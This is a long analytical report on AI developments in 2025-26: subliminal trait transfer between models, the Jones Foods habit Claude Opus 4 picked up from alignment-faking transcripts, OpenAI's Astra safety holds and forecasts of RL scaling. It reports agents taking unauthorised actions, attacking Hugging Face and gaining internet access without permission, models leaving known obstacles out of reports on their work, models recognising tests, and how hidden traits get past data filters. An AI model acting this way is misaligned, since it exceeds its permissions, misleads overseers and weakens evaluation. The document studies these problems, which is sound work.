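In September 2026, OpenAI said it would publish reports of misaligned behaviour sooner, even if it had not yet explained or fixed the behaviour (Pearl, 2026, *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*). If that policy had existed in November 2025 and covered something as mild as a verbal tic, outsiders could have known about the goblins five months earlier.

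### An owl in the numbers

OpenAI could search for "goblin" because the word appeared in the training text. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues had described what they called subliminal learning, in which a model inherits a trait from text that shows no sign of it.

The researchers first give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for instance, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. Finally, they fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal.

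Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, training the student on number lists the teacher had written. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another test, number lists from a misaligned teacher led the student to produce harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

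IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* quotes Cloud as saying, "We don't know exactly how it works". A toy model gives a rough idea. Suppose one parameter, θ, affects both how often a model writes 823 at a certain point in a list and how often it names the owl as its favourite animal:

| | Chance of writing 823 | Chance of naming the owl |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, θ = 0 | 2% | 12% |
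| Teacher with the owl prompt, equivalent to θ = 1 | 3% | 60% |
| Student after training on the lists, θ = 1 | 3% | 60% |

Nobody reading the lists would notice that 823 appears 3% of the time instead of 2%. But a student that starts at θ = 0 and learns to match the 3% ends up at θ = 1, so it also names the owl 60% of the time. This would explain why the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. In a model with different parameters, the frequency of 823 may depend on something unrelated to owls.

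### Why filtering doesn't remove the trait

A filter can only remove text it can detect as a sign of the trait, and no single list reveals that the number 823 was slightly more likely to appear. Some researchers have therefore looked for the tokens that carry the most information about the teacher's preference. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the five most informative tokens in each sequence account for about 67% of the measurable difference between an owl-loving model and a neutral one. Finding these tokens requires the models' probabilities, and they look like ordinary numbers even to a reader who knows about the owls.

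Removing the revealing tokens also helps less as the dataset grows. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports an experiment that excluded from training the first token in each example where the teacher differed from the untrained student. With 10,000 examples, this cut the measured shift towards the teacher's trait from 2.0 to 1.1. With 60,000 examples, the shift fell only from 8.5 to 7.1, so most of the signal was in other tokens.

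On-policy distillation leaves even less to filter, because the trait passes through the teacher's token probabilities rather than its text. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used number lists to give models a hidden bias and found that on-policy distillation needed much less data than training on fixed teacher outputs. A specialist with an odd preference might pass it on this way during a merge, but the teacher's bias in this experiment came from a prompt, not from RL.

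The same could happen when a model only chooses the data. Feng and colleagues tested logit-linear selection, which starts with existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Researchers calculate how much a prompt about loving owls raises the teacher's relative preference for the preferred answer in each pair, keep the pairs with the largest increases, and train a student on them with DPO. The student can pick up the love of owls even though the teacher wrote none of the text.

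### When does hidden transfer happen?

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in ordinary training. Most experiments with open-weight models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small addition to them. Full fine-tuning of a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA instead adds the product of two thin matrices, which at rank 1 contain only 8,000 numbers in total.

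Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which would leave companies that fine-tune all of a model's parameters with little to worry about. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) had already found that a bias could reach the student without LoRA when researchers put it into the teacher by changing the teacher's internal activations instead of its prompt.

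Feng and colleagues then showed that the peak came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank. When each rank used its best rate, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set many times did not have the same effect as adding new lists.

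In the toy model, changing θ is the simple way to fit the numbers. A student with more freedom can memorise the lists instead, but memorising becomes harder as the number of lists grows. Feng and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, hidden transfer is more likely with large datasets, such as those companies use.

However, their figures probably overstate the risk in practice. They picked the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each case, while a company would pick one for other reasons. Every list in their data also came from one teacher with one bias, whereas a company's SFT data usually has many sources.

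Nief and colleagues raise another doubt that these results don't resolve. They trained a student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, and under that prompt it named the wolf in 98% of its answers. Under a different system prompt, it named the wolf in about 1%. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt they had used in training, so they would not have seen this drop. OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

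### Do the goblins need a hidden channel?

OpenAI found a reward that favoured goblins and SFT examples that mentioned them. Ordinary imitation of those examples would be enough to explain the habit, without subliminal learning. The owl experiments matter more for fixing the habit, because they raise the possibility that a model could learn it from text written by an affected model even after a filter has removed every mention of creatures.

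A closer comparison is phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary requests instead of continuing lists of numbers. Researchers give the teacher a preference, such as admiration for the United Kingdom, then remove every answer that refers to the country. They filter with fixed rules and a model that is told the target preference and checks for subtle hints. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when they started from a different model than the teacher. Feng and colleagues report that later investigation found faint traces of the preference in the filtered text, which people and models could often identify.

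OpenAI's filter might have a similar weakness. An answer without goblins can still have the whimsical tone that tends to come with them, and a student model that learns the tone may mention creatures itself. One could test this by training two copies of a model on creature-free text, the first on text from a model with the habit and the second on text from a model without it. If the first copy mentioned more goblins, the filter would not have been enough. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) describes a cheap way to run such experiments on open-weight models. His example of a possible teacher is Google's Gemma 3, which expresses negative emotions unusually often.

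Transfer through a hidden signal like the one in the number lists would also depend on whether OpenAI's successive models share a starting model. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the same initial training, the conditions are similar to those in Cloud's experiment. If they don't, Feng and colleagues' results suggest that any such transfer would be weak.

### A chicken company and other habits in Claude

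Anthropic describes a different case in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes brought up Jones Foods, a fictional factory-farming chicken company. In one test the user wrote "How are you?" and started the model's reply with a tag for private reasoning. The model reasoned about its duty to put Jones Foods' interests first and avoid supporting animal welfare, then gave a normal, friendly answer.

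Jones Foods came from an earlier paper in which researchers told a Claude model fictional facts about its training. About 150,000 transcripts from those experiments were public and ended up in Opus 4's initial training data, without the system prompts that explained the fiction. Anthropic believes Opus 4 learned to fill in the missing information. A model can therefore inherit a habit from published research that its developers never chose to reuse.

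To repair it, Anthropic trained Opus 4 on the paper's prompts with answers based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that the transcripts had not influenced. This removed most of the behaviour. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-5.5, Anthropic found the problem before release and had an unaffected model to base the training on. It also began adding a machine-readable marker to its published transcripts so that developers can exclude them from training. But Anthropic could no longer rely on the paper's tests for Opus 4, because the model had been trained on them.

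Good habits can also fail to carry over. Early versions of Opus 4 obeyed harmful system prompts far more often than previous Claude models, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. Anthropic thinks this was part of the cause. Several changes to the training brought the final model's rate back to about that of the previous models.

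The same document describes a habit that several Claude models share. When Anthropic let two copies of Opus 4 talk freely, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by the thirtieth turn, often with Sanskrit and emojis. Something similar happened within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role. Anthropic had not trained for this. Later models may have learned it from text written by earlier ones, but similar rewards or the same initial training data could also have produced it separately in each model. Anthropic does not describe an audit of rewards or SFT data like the one OpenAI carried out for the goblins, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

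## OpenAI's Astra models and training held back for safety

From July 2026, OpenAI delayed several training runs and releases because its newest models might carry out serious cyberattacks, either for a malicious user or without being asked. The training holds lasted between eleven days and about six weeks. OpenAI imposed them partly because of its own rules and partly because of incidents that those rules had not prevented.

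### What "High" and "Critical" require

OpenAI first published its rules for dangerous capabilities in December 2023. The version in force in 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
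| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits relevant flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or attacks such targets in new ways when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a capable mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Does AI research at a superhuman level, or brings a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

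Before OpenAI releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. RL can continue in the meantime, so the rating may not delay the release if the safeguards are ready when the model is. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development, including training, until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

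OpenAI itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### Did OpenAI's warnings come true?

In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. More specific warnings followed:

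| Threshold | Warning | First model | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | June 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | about 1 month |
| Cybersecurity, High | December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | about 2 months |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

ChatGPT agent is a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, 16 security researchers with doctorates had 40 hours to attack it and found seven universal exploits. OpenAI announced no hold for this testing, which seems to have been part of its ordinary preparations for release. OpenAI gave its December warning in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, which also set out planned safeguards, such as training models to refuse harmful requests.

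Both warnings about High came true within about two months, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI can forecast well. OpenAI also applied the labels, and it treated both models as High as a precaution, without definitive proof that they had the ability. It could therefore fulfil its own prediction just by being careful. It also had access to models that outsiders couldn't see. OpenAI was probably already testing ChatGPT agent a month before its release, which would make the June warning closer to a disclosure than a forecast.

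OpenAI had stronger evidence for Astra's Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

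OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity came less than seven months after its first High one. People outside the company who needed to prepare for it had less than four weeks' specific notice before its release.

### From the July incident to Astra's release

The safety holds of 2026 began before anyone had rated Astra. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the internal model that produced May's result on distances between points took unauthorised actions during limited staff use. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added safeguards and restored limited access. It didn't disclose how long the pause lasted.

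OpenAI published that account on 20 July. On the same day, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), it discovered that its agents were attacking the AI company Hugging Face. It stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work case by case. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Kahn dates this pause to late July. OpenAI first made its length public on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

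Astra had played no part in the attack. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

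As of 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects and OpenAI's largest planned RL run were still on hold, though smaller training runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical and said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. On 3 September it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, and in *GPT-6 Astra* it promised paying ChatGPT users access over the following days.

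Whether OpenAI followed its own framework depends on how strictly one reads it. A strict reader could argue that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. On a looser reading, the rule applies only once OpenAI has decided that a model is Critical. By then it had new security requirements in place, so it never had to halt all development. The looser reading gives OpenAI a reason to decide on safeguards before deciding on the rating, which may be good for safety, but it also lets OpenAI choose when its strictest rule begins to apply.

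### A second pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI soon had to pause training again after a research model gained limited internet access without permission. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, while Kahn, citing OpenAI's technical report, dates it to 20 September.

The later date, 20 September, is right. OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the post as saying that RL training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. A pause from 2 September would have lasted 29 days, and that date may be a typo that dropped the zero from 20.

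The incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new security requirements. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every one that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

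OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. In late September the company held it back because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's stated reason was the model's behaviour, not a new dangerous ability.

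OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer intends. But when reporting on their work, they left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect.

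### Held training and held release

| What OpenAI held back | Dates in 2026 | Length | Type of hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on models meant for deployment | from late July | 2 weeks | Training |
| Largest frontier RL run | 20 July at the earliest to 28 August | up to 39 days | Training |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September | 27 days | Release, and some training |
| RL and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Training |
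| GPT-6.1 Astra | from late September | never released | Release |

The lengths of these holds can't be added together because the first three overlapped. The 27 days for Astra also don't measure how late it was, because OpenAI had announced no earlier release date and would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing. But the two-week pause in RL had already covered some of Astra's training, so part of the delay may have come before 7 August.

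The 39 days can't have delayed GPT-6 Astra, because the run OpenAI held was for future versions of the model. They are also an upper limit on any delay because it isn't clear how far the run had got when the hold began. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August, but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it.

For GPT-6.1, the best measure of the delay is the wait for its replacement. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1's planned release, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned.

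Delaying a release widens the gap between a company's best internal model and the one outsiders can use, while pausing training temporarily narrows it. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months and the usual release delay is three months, a company's best internal model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its public one can. If the company delays its next release by a month, the ratio rises to 2. If it pauses training for a month but keeps releasing finished models, the ratio falls to about 1.4 and later returns to 1.7, and every later model arrives a month late.

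A release hold therefore increases insiders' lead over the public, while a training hold reduces the company's lead over competitors. Epoch AI estimated the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models at four months, so a complete one-month stop at the leading company could use up a quarter of its lead. OpenAI lost less than that because much of its work continued. In September, it stressed that the summer pause had not halted all research.

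### Anthropic's holds

Anthropic also held back some training that summer. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks, with any tools needed, that a model practises and is scored on. A developer can pause some environments and keep training on others, so this hold was probably narrower than OpenAI's two-week pause. Any delay this caused can't be calculated from "several weeks" alone.

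Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its control over them. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in its revised policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. In August, neither company did what its written policy would have led readers to expect. Anthropic paused some training, while OpenAI, which still had a formal rule about halting, let part of its work on Astra continue.

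When Anthropic earlier held back Claude Mythos Preview, it published information about the model before releasing it widely. In April, it gave its cybersecurity partners access and published the model's evaluation results for everyone. Axios reports that it released a safer version in June. Outsiders therefore learned what the model could do six weeks after its first known internal use, while ordinary customers got a similar model roughly three and a half months after that use.

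OpenAI restricted one of Astra's abilities instead of the whole model. Ordinary subscribers could use Astra for spreadsheets or mathematics within days of the launch, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. A wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

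Astra's private lag therefore depends on the ability. The lag ended in early September for most abilities, but for the most dangerous cyber skills it continued for everyone outside the approved groups and may never end. This approach gets most of a model's benefits to the public sooner than withholding the model completely would, but it relies on the refusals working. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

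### A few weeks, or a longer lag?

In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI expected confidence in safety to increasingly determine the pace of AI progress, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. The completed holds only modestly support this. Astra was released 27 days after OpenAI raised the possibility of a Critical rating, while GPT-4, which predated OpenAI's framework, was released about seven months after its initial training. OpenAI's next flagship came only 75 days after Astra, despite an 11-day pause and a cancelled release between the two.

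The new safeguards may matter more than the pauses, because they use computing power in every run. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) being monitored. The figure varies a good deal between tasks. If generating rollouts takes half the computing power of an RL run and OpenAI monitors all of it, monitoring adds 10% to the total, and a ten-week run takes eleven weeks on the same hardware. Four such runs in a row would take four extra weeks, about as long as the wait for Astra.

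OpenAI could avoid that delay by buying more hardware or making the monitoring more efficient. It requires this monitoring only for RL and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. RL on mathematics problems without tools would therefore avoid most of the overhead. Meeting the stricter security requirements also took a lot of engineering work, but much of it should not need repeating for the next model.

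Future models could be held back for longer if they reach higher thresholds. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A High rating in that area requires stronger security but no additional safeguards before release, so it need not cause a delay. A Critical rating would again require OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Specifying them would probably be harder than it was for cyberattacks, since OpenAI warns in its framework that progress at the Critical level could be too fast for its existing methods of oversight.

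Showing that a model is safe may also take longer. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI would then have to spend more time finding better evidence or release the model with less confidence.

Holds that have already ended are likely to be shorter than those still in place. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was still unreleased on 1 December, 84 days after OpenAI announced the result. That wait is already more than twice as long as the longest training hold in the table, though OpenAI has not said how much of it is due to safety.

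## Predicting what more reinforcement learning will produce

OpenAI's warnings about Astra came from testing a model it had already trained. To prepare safeguards earlier, a developer has to forecast what a training run will produce before paying for it. Researchers have tried fitting curves to training runs, adding up the available computing power and extending trends in test results, while companies and individual experts have made public predictions. Each approach now has at least a short track record.

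### Fitting a curve to a training run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) studying whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, and C is the computing power used so far. R starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling of A. C_mid is the computing power at which the run has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

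Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The table compares this curve with a log-linear rule, which adds the same amount for every fourfold increase in computing power:

| GPU-hours | Curve with a ceiling | Log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 160,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 640,000 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The two differ by less than 0.01 between 10,000 and 40,000 hours, so a developer who stopped in that range would have trouble telling which one the run was following.

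The team's main test was a 100,000-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model using ScaleRL, a recipe that combines existing methods such as CISPO. A curve fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.645. Fitting the whole run gave 0.655, within the error margin of 0.02 that the team had estimated by repeating a smaller run three times. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same early data, which would mean solving every problem on every attempt.

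This prediction succeeded, but it was easier than the size of the run suggests. With the fitted values (B of 1.7 and C_mid of about 10,900 hours), the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and would make 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 0.03 to the success rate, which is not much more than the error margin.

The method also works only while training stays stable. When Khatri and colleagues ran plain GRPO for longer, it became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many rollouts hit the length limit. This instability can't be predicted from a curve fitted to the stable part of the run. Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of rollouts that get cut off, since training usually broke down when that share reached 10 to 15%.

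Fitted curves are more useful for comparing methods, because a method that leads early can have a lower ceiling. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which *Dr. GRPO* had questioned, made little difference. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing ScaleRL's components one at a time, including the precision fix, hardly changed the ceiling and mostly made training less efficient. This fits the earlier evidence that refinements to GRPO mainly make training steadier and more efficient.

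The ceiling applies only to a particular model and set of training data. With the same recipe, a larger mixture-of-experts model had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of its RL computing power. Because a company's next model will usually start from a different base, the company can't forecast that model's performance by extending the previous model's curve.

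### Success outside the training problems

Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 problems they had held out from the training collection. These were new to the model but very similar to the ones it was trained on. In some runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while success on the held-out problems kept rising, so the fitted curve would not have shown the plateau.

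Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried the same kind of forecast on outside tests. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted both the curve with a ceiling and the log-linear rule, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. Their forecasts were good for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning. A model trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear rule more closely, while one also trained on code levelled off, a difference that the close early fit had not revealed.

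RL on mathematics can also improve one model's performance on other tasks and worsen another's. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Even in mathematics, training often raised the success rate for single attempts but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the Qwen model had rarely solved, training raised both its single-attempt score, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

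Their explanation is that RL changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although about 13% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that did not appear in the base model's samples. If training favours exhaustive search and a new task needs algebra, the model may do worse on that task even as its training score rises. Predicting how well a model will perform in use would therefore require knowing which strategies the new tasks need.

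### How long can RL compute keep growing?

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, bases its forecast on the computing power that companies have. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, and released it four months later. The tenfold figure almost certainly covers only the RL stage. Total training compute at the leading companies was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon match the compute used in the largest complete training runs, and could then grow only as fast as total training compute.

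Suppose RL starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months. The two are equal after t months when

0.01 × 10^(t/4) = 4^(t/12)

which gives t = 2 / (1/4 − 0.602/12), or about ten months. Other starting shares change the answer surprisingly little:

| RL compute at the start, relative to the total | Months until they are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 3.75% | 7 |
| 20% | 3.5 |

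The last two rows use estimates of RL compute as a share of pre-training compute for DeepSeek's models. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, based on 100,000 GPU-hours of RL. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 20% for R1, based on the number of tokens generated. The second estimate is more than five times the first, but the resulting dates for the limit are less than four months apart. The growth rate affects the date much more. If RL compute started at 1% and grew tenfold only once a year, it would take about five years to catch up.

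After the two become equal, the next tenfold increase in RL compute takes about 20 months instead of four. Under the log-linear rule, each tenfold increase brings the same gain, so progress from RL compute alone would slow to a fifth of its earlier rate. Epoch AI expected RL compute to reach this limit by 2026 if rapid scaling continued, and thought progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards. It also warned that companies could run short of suitable problems before then, but said they could keep improving their models through better data and algorithms.

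The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but checking it against 2026 requires knowing RL's share of training compute, and most leading developers disclose little about that. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported log-linear gains in training scores for Muse Spark, a model from April 2026. This supports the assumption that equal gains need ever larger increases in compute, but it doesn't show how close Meta was to the limit.

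Progress did not clearly slow in 2026. METR's measurements of task length rose sharply in the spring, and OpenAI's mathematical results followed in the autumn. Either RL had not reached the limit, or better algorithms, data and base models made up for slower growth in computing power. The forecast about computing power could therefore be right even though the expected slowdown in progress hasn't appeared.

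Safety holds complicate this method less than one might expect, because a hold on one model can change which models a company trains without much changing the total amount of training. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra, computing power for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). RL on its other models grew by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that the total fell by about 2%.

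### Does RL learn too little from each rollout?

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. He estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of RL training than from an hour of pre-training.

In pre-training, a model learns from every token, while RL with a right-or-wrong score gives it one result for the whole rollout. That result carries at most one bit of information, which happens when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it carries 0.08 bits. If a rollout is 10,000 tokens long and each token of ordinary text provides about one bit, RL provides at least 10,000 times less information per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it is scored, the factor is a million. By this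 argument, RL becomes less efficient as developers train models on longer tasks.

In *How well does RL scale*, Ord argues that much of the benefit of RL comes from helping a model use longer answers well. In one comparison of a reasoning model with its likely base model, RL raised the score somewhat at the same answer length, but making answers about 30 times as long raised it much more. The developer pays for RL once, while users pay for the longer answers every time. Ord estimates that a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL compute.

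Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) accepts the framing as useful but replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. If that cost fell tenfold a year, for example, then after about 18 months answers 30 times as long would cost the same as today's. Epoch AI also considers the data on RL scaling thin, which makes extrapolation over several orders of magnitude doubtful.

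Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. Much of the information in a web page concerns its exact wording, whereas a single score can show whether a solution worked. On-policy distillation partly avoids the problem of sparse feedback, because a teacher model scores every token. In Alibaba's comparison, it beat RL with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Some model still has to learn the skill through RL first, but its developer can then transfer the skill to other models with less compute.

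ScaleRL gives Ord's argument mixed support. On the fitted curve for the 100,000-hour run, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes about 13 times as much computing power, far less than a million times. Beyond that, more RL on the same set-up adds almost nothing. In a separate comparison, letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. This slowed early training, and longer answers also cost more to run, as Ord would expect.

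OpenAI's use of its models in 2026 fits his point about running costs. OpenAI says that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These figures show that useful agents can be expensive to run, but not how much of the cost is due to RL.

### Extending the trend in task length

METR, the outside evaluator, forecasts from results instead of training inputs. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR forecasts whether near-future models could speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own outside a company's control.

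After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further "incremental" development was unlikely to bring either danger. METR had defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, according to its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The forecast did not cover larger improvements, so it was nearly impossible to prove wrong. METR recognised that the definition was circular. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, it instead looked six months ahead, assuming no exceptional breakthrough or jump in computing power.

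The new model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. To project future time horizons, METR resampled its data many times and calculated the growth rate and starting point for each sample. It moved each starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had already had a similar model internally for that long. METR's upper limit for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, with 97.5% of the projections below it.

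A simpler calculation shows roughly how cautious that was. November to April is about five months, and the 60 days bring the total to seven. If the horizon doubles every seven months, which was the long-run rate at the time, it grows from 2.7 hours to 5.4. If it doubles every four months, as it had more recently, it grows to about 9 hours. According to METR, most other reasonable ways of extending the trend also stayed below 20 hours.

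Later measurements make the forecast look good for OpenAI, but less so for the whole industry:

| Model | Announced or released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | about 6.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

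The figure for GPT-5.3-Codex comes second-hand from AIgazine. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, among the models without a measured horizon. So the forecast probably held for OpenAI's models, but it can't be checked directly against the strongest one available that month.

Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours seems to exceed the 13-hour limit of METR's forecast, but it could be above or below the limit after adjusting for changes in METR's measurements. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new ones, and multiplying the forecast by the same ratio raises the limit to about 21 hours. METR then corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the adjusted limit could be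 as low as 17 hours. The forecast was also based only on OpenAI's models.

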